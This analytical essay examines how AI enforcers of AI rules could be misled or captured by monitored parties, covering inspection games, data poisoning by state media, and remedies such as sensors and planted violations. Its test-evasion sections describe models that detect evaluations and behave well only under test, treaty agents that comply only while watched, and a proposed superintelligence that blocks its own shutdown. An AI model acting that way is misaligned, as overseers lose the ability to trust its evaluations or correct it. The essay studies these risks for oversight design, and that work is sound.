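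The comparison with random guessing may make the models look more alike than they are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they include. If one wrong answer is a common misconception, people would tend to share it too. Human inspectors who took the same training course also share blind spots, so a designer would want to know how often inspectors make the same mistakes before concluding that models are worse.

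Even a few shared weaknesses limit what extra models can achieve. Suppose there are 20 models, one trick in ten fools all of them, and each other trick has an independent 22% chance of fooling any given model. Each model then fails about 30% of the time. All 20 fail at once about 10% of the time, and adding another 20 models would not lower that figure.

A monitored party that found such a trick could use it at every site until somebody noticed. The operator could then correct every copy of the model at once, which is faster than retraining 20 people. Shared errors would therefore do the most damage where nothing later reveals a missed violation, as with a hidden training run.

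### Adapting to a stable rule

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues model what happens when people know the rule that will judge them. The enforcer first announces its rule. A party with features *x* can then change them to *y*, and chooses *y* to maximise

*f(y) − c(x, y)*,

where *f(y)* is what the resulting verdict is worth to it and *c(x, y)* is the cost of the change. It changes its features whenever the better verdict is worth more than the change costs.

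Suppose an enforcer scores data centres from 0 to 100 on how closely their network traffic resembles a forbidden training run. Before operators adapt, every site above 50 is violating the rule and every site below 50 is complying. An operator can reroute traffic to lower its score at a cost of $1 million a point, and clearance is worth $10 million. If the enforcer clears sites that score up to 50, violators with original scores up to 60 will pay to lower their scores to 50.

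The enforcer can allow for this by lowering the cutoff to 40. Adapting then becomes too expensive for violators, and the enforcer again clears only compliant sites. But compliant sites that originally scored between 40 and 50 must now spend up to $10 million each to disguise lawful work.

Hardt and colleagues show how to compute a nearly optimal rule of this kind for certain types of cost, if the enforcer knows the costs. If new software let operators reroute traffic at half the price, violators with original scores up to 60 could get under the line at 40. If the score came from a log that operators could edit for free, no line would separate violators from compliant operators.

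Human enforcers face the same problem, as Volkswagen's test software and the German banks' risk estimates show, but it could be worse for an AI because its verdicts may be more consistent. An operator that could submit trial cases would need seven to find a cut-off on a 100-point scale to within a point, because each answer halves the remaining range. The operator would learn much less from seven answers if human officials judged the cases and their cut-offs varied by ten points from one person to the next. An operator with its own copy of the enforcer's model could run the trials in private.

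This part of the comparison is inferred from a model. It presents designers with a difficulty, because people who appeal an AI's decision will reasonably expect it to treat like cases alike, and a monitored party could exploit that consistency.

### Training data that monitored parties write

An enforcer built on a language model would also learn from text that monitored parties published years before any inspection. Most research on this kind of influence concerns governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for long passages that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

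The researchers then gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. This is the study's best evidence of causation, because the researchers controlled the extra training data.

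Waight and colleagues could not do the same with commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. Human raters found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China than its English answer 75% of the time on questions about Chinese politics, and about 50% of the time on questions unrelated to China. In a comparison of 37 countries, where the press was less free, several commercial models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Factors other than state media could explain part of these differences. Larger models did not do better in this test. On questions about China, an AI judge found the Chinese answer more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus.

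An enforcer that looked up documents could be influenced in a similar way. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave four older models articles from state media and asked which country a disputed territory belonged to. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in 2, compared with answers given without documents. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for contested borders, so this does not show exactly how much accuracy the models lost.

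Li and colleagues also had the models read pooled articles from all the countries claiming a territory. The models' answers became more consistent across languages than when they read only one country's media, but agreed least with Wikipedia. An enforcer between two rival states might similarly read both sides' accounts and reach a stable but wrong verdict. Milgrom and Roberts's more hopeful result about competing suppliers of information assumes that the decision maker can verify what the suppliers report, which a model reading two governments' news articles usually cannot do.

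Other studies found weaker or contrary effects. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 on false claims from Pravda, a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the network, usually noting that its claims were unverified or disputed. The paper found little evidence that Russia had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. The chatbots cited Pravda almost only when answering narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little, which the paper calls data voids.

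The study used only 13 prompts, but it is a useful check on the more alarming claims. It is less reassuring for enforcement, because an enforcer would often ask narrow questions. If it asked why a new cooling system draws extra power at night, the only published sources might be from the operator and the manufacturer.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models, adapted by developers from the same base model for different language communities, on ten contested narratives from Russia's war in Ukraine. The Russian-oriented model rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted it least when asked in Russian. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that a model's intended audience is a poor guide to its slant.

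Developers can filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers filtered Russian-language web text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Blocking official websites would not be enough, since Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of their matching documents came from known government or news sites. Filtering by topic catches more, but if developers removed the industry's writing about cooling systems, the enforcer would know less about them.

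None of these studies tested whether the slant changes a verdict under a specific rule. A model with a favorable view of a government could still count that government's chips correctly. The influence seems more likely to matter when the enforcer must judge whether an excuse is plausible or a practice is normal. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, so it would not count as capture. But they warn that governments now have a reason to seek it, and their smaller study of vaccine schedules suggests that other institutions can influence models too. Companies might be able to do the same.

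### When the monitored party has AI too

An AI enforcer could compare every entry in a company's accounts with every related invoice, shift schedule and power reading. Suppose it cross-checks 500 entries that a person has falsified, and each has a 1% chance of containing a detectable mistake. The chance that all 500 pass is about 0.7%. If the company's own AI falsifies the entries and the chance of a detectable mistake in each falls to 0.01%, the chance that all 500 pass rises to about 95%. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate how a company's use of AI could erase most of the gain from checking documents against one another. AI would help the company much less if the enforcer compared the entries with a meter that the company cannot alter.

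The company also has advantages that don't depend on the quality of its AI. It knows what it is hiding, and it can revise its story in private until its own checking model finds no fault. The enforcer sees only the final version. A company that develops AI may also have an unreleased model more capable than any available to the enforcer.

Shared errors could make this contest more uneven. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others' answers, and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. A grader marked a wrong answer correct if it had given the same answer itself. The overrating was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. An enforcer checking an explanation written by a related model might therefore miss the mistakes that both models make.

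Competitors, journalists and public interest groups could help the enforcer by using AI to examine the same records. But they would need access to those records, and much of what AI companies give regulators is confidential.

### Models that behave differently under test

Some rules would require an enforcer to judge how an AI model behaves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. He contrasts these models with a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot fully examine that program because its maker treats it as a trade secret, so forcing disclosure would largely solve the problem. Rost argues that for the most advanced models, even full access to the weights and training logs would not be enough.

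He offers this as a hypothesis. It rests on one analyst's comparison of six governance arrangements, and he acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may just have been the weakest ones. But if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an enforcer can't rely on test results to show how often it breaks rules. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of its tasks. If it behaves the same way under test, there is only about a 5% chance that 100 tests would all miss the problem. But if it detects every test and behaves well during each one, a million tests would find nothing.

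This would resemble the Volkswagen case, except that the developer might not have intended it or known about it. Without that intent it would not be capture, but the enforcer would still clear a model that breaks the rules. An honest developer could hand over everything it had and still pass on its own mistake. A human enforcer relying on the same tests would be misled too, so the weakness grows because the enforcer is monitoring an AI model. Using an AI as the enforcer adds to the weakness only if it shares blind spots with the monitored model.

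### The case for expecting less capture

A supporter of AI enforcement could reply that these risks should be weighed against how human agencies perform. An AI could have checked every loan daily, comparing the German banks' risk estimates with one another and with the interest rates the banks charged. In Gujarat, software could have used the submitted reports alone to flag the cluster of readings just under the particulate limit.

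The Gujarat case also shows the limit of this argument. The pollution board's officials already distrusted the audits, and finding the pattern sooner would not have given them measurements they could act on.

An AI might also be more consistently sceptical than a person. In the earlier example, an operator sends 40 explanations for jumps in power use, and the enforcer can verify five. If ten are false and the enforcer picks its five at random, it has a 78% chance of including at least one false explanation. If it then rejects every explanation the operator cannot prove, flooding would probably backfire. A tired official who has dealt politely with the operator for years might be less strict. METR's credulous analyst shows that a capable model is not automatically this sceptical, so designers would have to train for scepticism and test it.

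An AI enforcer would not soften a report to repay a company's help or to be invited back, unless its designers had told it to protect its access or its operator had told it to save money. This is probably its clearest advantage over human enforcers, since much of the evidence about them involves careers, fees and future invitations.

### Verdict on each part

Each verdict compares an AI enforcer with a human agency that has the same legal powers.

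| Part of the channel | Likely change | Evidence | Condition | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read and analyse | Shrinks | METR's use of an AI analyst | The model reads critically | That the gain carries over to routine enforcement |
| Reliance on industry expertise | Shrinks | Models' broad technical knowledge | The relevant methods are public, and no monitored party controls the model | The size of the reduction |
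| Career and social ties | Shrink | An AI has no career to advance | Ties do not influence its operators or appeal judges instead | That no similar bias replaces them |
| Facts only the monitored party holds | Persist | Ball's list of developers' tasks | No independent source exists | Little |
| Need for access | Persists | Iran's withdrawal of access | The enforcer cannot compel entry | How far AI changes the leverage |
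| Shared errors | May grow | Kim and colleagues on models' mistakes | Inspectors use the same or similar models | That inspection errors behave like test errors, and that people share fewer |
| Adaptation to a stable rule | May grow | Hardt and colleagues' model, Volkswagen, German banks | Verdicts are predictable and the evidence is cheap to change | That AI verdicts would be easier to predict |
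| Training data written by monitored parties | May grow | Waight and colleagues, with mixed results elsewhere | Few others write about the subject, and the judgment is open to interpretation | That a slant in opinions affects verdicts |
| Monitored parties' own AI | May grow | Kim and colleagues on models as graders | The enforcer relies on documents more than on independent measurements | Which side gains more |
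| Models that behave differently under test | May grow, for human enforcers too | Rost's hypothesis | The rule concerns a model's behaviour, and the model can recognise tests | How often this would change a verdict |

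## Reducing the dependence and testing for what remains

To reduce an AI enforcer's dependence on the parties it monitors, designers have to change where its information comes from or deter those parties from interfering with that information. Each remedy leaves some dependence, so designers also need ways to measure what remains.

### Sensors the operator does not control

The most direct remedy is for the enforcer to take its own measurements. Baker and colleagues propose network taps or power sensors that inspectors could add to a data centre's existing chips. The power sensors would also require a trusted facility for rerunning declared jobs.

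Baker and colleagues think that either approach could eventually verify compliance without the other, but they expect that a determined state could get around both until engineers solve a long list of open problems. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk in and count chips does not need chips that report their own location. But a government can withdraw that access, so relying on inspectors replaces a technical weakness with government leverage over the enforcer.

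An enforcer can also reduce how much it needs to know. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is fast enough to send answers to users, but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a training run spread across many such groups. Inspectors would monitor the connections and would not need to read the operator's code. However, the restriction would also prevent the data centre from doing large training runs that are lawful. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

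### Random inspection

Inspections cost less than constant monitoring if the enforcer makes only a few. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which began with arms control problems in the 1960s and now includes auditing and environmental monitoring. Its models allow for an inspectee who manipulates data to hide a violation.

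Suppose a violation gains an operator 10. If the enforcer detects it, the operator forfeits the gain and pays a further 90. Let *r* be the inspection rate and *d* the detection probability. A violation is then worth *10 − 100rd* to the operator on average, and complying is worth 0, so the enforcer deters violations if

*rd ≥ 0.1*.

If inspections detect 80% of violations, the enforcer has to inspect 12.5% of the time. If the operator's control of the data cuts detection to 20%, the required rate rises to 50%. For 400 sites, that means 200 inspections per period instead of 50. The enforcer could keep to 50 inspections by raising the penalty from 90 to 390, if the law allowed it and the operator could pay. If the penalty stayed at 90 and detection fell below 10%, even inspecting every site every period would not be enough.

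False accusations make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of complying. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of the compliant sites they visit, and each accusation costs the site 90, the required rates rise to about 13% and 65%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures can still produce compliance when false alarms are possible. But most accusations may be false if most sites comply, and *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the same problem, notes that inspectees comply in the vast majority of cases. If 2% of 1,000 inspected sites are violating and inspections detect 80% of them, inspectors will correctly accuse 16 sites and, at the same 5% error rate, wrongly accuse 49. The enforcer would need a second check before imposing a sanction.

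### Why the enforcer should announce its rate

Keeping operators unsure of the inspection rate won't prevent all violations if the enforcer is free to change that rate. Once everyone complies, inspections find nothing, and the enforcer could save money by stopping them. Operators can predict this, so some of them will violate.

As an invented example, suppose the enforcer loses 1 for each inspection, 5 for each violation it detects and 30 for each violation it misses. An inspection again has an 80% chance of detecting a violation. Without a commitment, in equilibrium the enforcer inspects 12.5% of the time and operators violate 5% of the time, giving the enforcer an average loss of 1.5 per site. If it publicly commits to inspecting just over 12.5% of the time, operators do best to comply, and its loss falls to about 0.125 per site. The number of inspections is almost the same in both cases.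 Operators are hardly any worse off, because violating already gained them nothing on average.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a version of this result for inspections spread over many periods, building on earlier work by the game theorist Michael Maschler. The inspector commits to the same odds it would have used anyway, and the inspectee complies for as long as inspections remain.

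That last condition is a problem for an enforcer with a fixed quota. Suppose it can make one visit in twelve months, and the operator knows this. After the visit, the operator can violate for the rest of the year. With the same gain and penalty, and visits that always detect a violation under way, von Stengel's solution gives the last month a 10 in 21 chance of being inspected, so the operator still gets at least one free month 52% of the time. The enforcer would do better to decide at random each month whether to visit. With a 12.5% chance each month, it would average 1.5 visits a year, but in about one year in 19 it would need to pay for four or more.

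von Stengel's inspector does not need to know how many violations the operator plans or whether any have already succeeded, provided the penalty is a fixed multiple of the gain. It does need to know how large the penalty is relative to the gain. If the violation in the example were really worth 30 and the further penalty stayed at 90, the required rate would be 31% instead of 12.5%. The operator knows what a violation is worth better than anyone else does, so the announced rate may itself rest on supplied information.

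An AI enforcer could keep to an announced inspection rate more easily than an agency whose managers want to save money after several quiet years. Outsiders would still need to check the rate, and von Stengel suggests using something like a roulette wheel, with a probability that anyone can verify.

### Penalties for missing data

An operator may be able to switch off a meter before violating a rule. Suppose the operator would gain 10 from the violation, a working meter would almost certainly expose it, and nothing else would. If the enforcer charges more than 10 for every gap in the readings, the operator can no longer profit by switching off the meter to hide the violation.

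The charge also falls on honest operators whose meters break. If that happens in 2% of periods, a charge of 10 costs them 0.2 per period on average. Treating every gap as a proven violation, with a penalty of 90, would cost them 1.8. But the smaller charge deters only operators who plan ahead. One that had already violated would pay 10 to destroy a reading that would cost it 100. A meter that transmits each reading immediately would prevent this.

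A backup meter would make a larger charge fairer. If two meters each fail by accident 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down only 0.04% of the time. That calculation doesn't hold if they share a power supply.

### Rivals and insiders

A rival may know which of a company's claims to doubt, but it also profits if the enforcer halts the company's work by mistake. The enforcer could require accusers to pay a deposit and keep it if the accusation fails. Suppose a halt would earn the rival $10 million, and a false accusation has a 20% chance of succeeding. With a deposit of $2.5 million, the rival would gain nothing on average from a false accusation. It would still gain $5 million on average from a true accusation with a 60% chance of succeeding. A public interest group gains no money from a halt and might be unable to risk the deposit, so the enforcer should waive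 it for accusers with no commercial stake.

Employees know things that sensors do not record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and suggest confidential reporting on a narrow range of subjects. They are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that someone will. If only five know, the chance is under 10%.

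The number of whistleblowers may shrink as AI agents replace staff. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about binding such agents to international agreements, expects agents loyal only to their government to be less likely than people to leak a violation and more likely to carry out an illegal order. These agents would also have no career or criminal record to protect.

### Tests the developer has not seen

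A developer that knows an evaluation's questions can train its model to answer them, so an enforcer can publish the rule but keep the questions secret and replace each one after use. Somebody then has to keep writing new questions, and a company that fails will reasonably want to see the test before it appeals. An independent judge could examine the questions instead, but the company would then be contesting evidence it had never seen.

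The questions are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can record them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's sensitive data from the other. The same mechanism could check that the evaluated model has the same code and weights as the one in use. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Secret questions would also fail if the model can tell it is being tested, so the enforcer would need some that look just like ordinary work.

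### Separate funding

An enforcer's funding should not depend on the goodwill of those it inspects. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that paying auditors from a central fund can help, although the experiment changed other things at the same time. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators also rules out financial control by the company they evaluate.

A common fund can still create a conflict of interest. If a levy on every working AI chip pays for the enforcer, the enforcer's budget falls each time it halts a data centre. The people who run the AI might be concerned about that loss, even though the AI itself would not be.

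An American agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling had a similar conflict before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro (2012) explains that the agency was responsible both for safety and for promoting the industry. He cites a report that found no safeguards to keep its permitting and enforcement officials fully independent of those who collected the government's oil and gas revenue.

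Fixing the enforcer's budget for several years would weaken the link between halting a site and losing money. It would not protect the enforcer from legislators when the budget came up for renewal, and Shapiro lists defunding agencies among the ways capture happens.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes reducing the need for inspection by changing states' own AI agents. These agents would carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might violate, interpret them and estimate the likelihood of a breach. It would refuse to act if that likelihood exceeded an agreed level. Two states that trusted each other's agents could accept fewer intrusive inspections.

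Each state would first have to verify the other's agents. The article acknowledges that even if both states published their agents' instructions, they would need to check that the agents ran on those instructions and kept doing so, and that an agent might follow the treaty only while someone was watching. The state being examined would supply the agent, the instructions and the logs, so the other state would still depend on it for information.

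A trusted execution environment might confirm that a state was running the agent both sides had tested, but it would not reveal a second agent the state had kept out of the agreement. In the article's version of this problem, a government routes forbidden work through agents in a department the treaty does not cover.

An agent that sincerely followed the treaty would still need accurate facts. If a government tells its agent to schedule a forbidden training run and labels the job as weather forecasting, an agent with no other source of information may find the job lawful. According to the article, an agent trained to please its users may also assume unlikely facts that favour its government. Two states' agents could then reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty.

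The other state also could not rely on an agent's account of its reasoning. The article describes experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law. The models could describe the correct method for identifying it, but further questioning suggested that they had searched the general literature instead of using that method. States might settle for testing whether agents' decisions are acceptable, whatever the reasoning behind them, but this works only if the agents behave the same way outside the test.

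In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that agents of this kind could probably be built from the AI systems of the time after a few years of research, but that building them from more capable systems might be extremely difficult. If the agents worked, they would probably be most useful for preventing breaches that a government had not intended, since a government that wanted to cheat could lie to its agents or use different ones.

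*Treaty-Following AI* also suggests that governments might deploy such agents to police AI agents run by private companies. The governments' agents would be AI enforcers and, like any other enforcer, would depend on the companies for information.

### Repeating decisions without the supplied data

An agency can measure how much a company's evidence changes an AI's decisions by giving a fresh copy of the AI the same case without that evidence. It cannot retest a human official this way, because she would remember what the company told her.

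Suppose an AI enforcer cleared 170 sites, and a copy using only independent sources clears 130 of them. The other 40 decisions depended on information from the monitored parties. This does not prove bias, because accurate information should clear some innocent sites. Inspectors should visit a random 20 of the 40 to check. If 18 comply, the supplied information mostly prevented wrongful sanctions, but if 12 are violating the rule, it mostly protected violators.

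The copy must not receive the company's evidence in another form, such as an agency summary based on the company's files. If the company also chose some of the AI's training examples, the agency would need to compare the AI with a model trained without them, which would cost much more. The comparison also cannot reveal a violation that both copies miss.

### Planting known violations

To learn how many violations the enforcer misses, someone has to stage violations and count how many it finds. For a rule on training runs, a cooperating data centre could secretly run a harmless job that has the same outward signs as a forbidden one. The enforcer's staff should not know which cases are real, and the AI should have no way of telling.

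The testers leave the site's records alone in half of the planted cases and change whatever a real operator could change in the other half. If the enforcer detects 40 of 50 violations in the first half and 10 of 50 in the second, control of the data has cut the detection probability from 80% to 20%. In the inspection example, the enforcer would then have to inspect 50% of the time instead of 12.5%.

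Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the measured 20% runs from about 11% to 33%, so the rate needed for deterrence could be anywhere from 30% to 89%. A cautious designer would plant more violations before announcing a rate. The estimate will also be too optimistic if real violators are more inventive than the testers. A former data centre engineer might therefore design better planted violations than the enforcer's own staff.

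### Checking whom the errors favour

If information from monitored parties distorts the enforcer's decisions, its errors should favour the parties that supply the most. Inspectors can check this by establishing the truth in a sample of cases. The sample should be random because the errors that come to light on their own would mostly be wrongful sanctions.

Suppose inspectors examine 200 sites that supplied most of the evidence about themselves and 200 that supplied little, and find 40 violators in each group. Among the heavy suppliers, the enforcer missed 20 violators and wrongly accused 2 compliant sites. Among the light suppliers, it missed 8 and wrongly accused 8. The error totals are not very different, at 22 and 16, but 91% of the errors in the first group favoured the site, compared with 50% in the second.

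The parties that supply the most information might have more complicated sites, where violations are harder to find. It would be better to compare the same sites before and after they receive an independent sensor. The enforcer could install the sensors in random order and use the sites still waiting for one to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Distinguishing capture from error

Shapiro proposes presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and letting the agency or the firms rebut the presumption. He reasons that most American regulatory laws call for as much protection as is reasonable, whereas industry usually wants as little as possible, so persistent agreement between agency and industry is suspicious. The presumption makes less sense for an enforcer with a few narrow rules. If it clears 98% of sites, perhaps 98% comply.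 The presumption should therefore depend on whether the enforcer's errors consistently favour the monitored party, rather than on how often its decisions do.

| What the tests and any investigation find | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Errors favour neither side | Error |
| Errors favour the monitored party, even without its data | A fault elsewhere, perhaps in the model's training, which needs its own investigation |
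| Errors favour the party only when the enforcer uses its data, but the party did not know the data were misleading | Error caused by information dependence |
| The party knowingly misled the enforcer, but its decisions returned to normal once it found out | Deception without a lasting shift |
| The party knowingly shaped or withheld information, and decisions kept moving in its favour as a result | Capture |

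The tests can show which way decisions shifted and whether information from the monitored party caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof also requires showing what the party intended, which the tests cannot do. Investigators would need other evidence for that, such as internal messages or a pattern of meters failing mainly when a reading would be damaging.

If errors consistently favour one operator, an enforcer can give that operator's data less weight and inspect its sites more often, even without proof of intent. It should penalise the operator for deception only once it has evidence that the operator acted deliberately.

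### An enforcer that needs nobody's cooperation

Most of these remedies require the enforcer to watch more closely. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralise information and power.

The objection becomes stronger if the remedies succeed. Access leverage helps violators, but it also lets states resist an enforcer that has become unjust or is acting on a serious mistake. An enforcer that needed nobody's cooperation would not face that check. The AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would be more powerful than any state, would keep improving itself, and would prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed in advance.

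Defenders of independent information can answer that it need not mean seeing more of everything. If an independent meter replaces an operator's own power figures, the enforcer still learns only how much power the site used. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to facilities with thousands of high-end chips, and use technology that checks the work done there without revealing it. This answer is good for declared sites but weaker for hidden ones, because finding those means searching power-grid data, trade records and satellite images that mostly concern people who have done nothing wrong.

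They can also argue that a single state's power to withdraw is a poor check, because the state with the most reason to use it may be the one breaking the rules. A better check would require several states to act together. Suppose five states run a sensor network in which each state's territory contains only sensors owned by the other four, and the enforcer's mandate lapses every year unless four of them renew it. Any two states could end the mandate by refusing to renew it, but a single violator could not. This would protect the public from a bad enforcer, but two violators could together remove a good one.

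The night-watchman post would allow the enforcer to be amended or retired only by consensus of the major powers, which gives a veto to any power that benefits from a faulty enforcer. If each of five powers had an independent 10% chance of benefiting, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would block the enforcer's retirement.

Designers could also separate the power to watch from the power to act. Where a monitoring device can also enforce a rule, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The night-watchman post considers dividing the work among three systems, one to choose an action, one to check that the mandate allows it and one to carry it out. This could stop a single system from exceeding its mandate, but all three might make the same mistake if they relied on the same false evidence. The post also suggests having an American and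 a Chinese system oversee each other, though it leaves open how they would settle a disagreement.

These replies are fairly convincing for an AI inspectorate without forces of its own. It could get its information independently and still rely on governments for money, electricity and the force behind its rulings. They are much less convincing for an AI more powerful than every state, because votes and divided roles would restrain it only if it obeyed them. Its designers would be relying entirely on having trained it correctly. If they were unsure of that, they would do better to leave states able to switch it off, even though it would then miss some violations.
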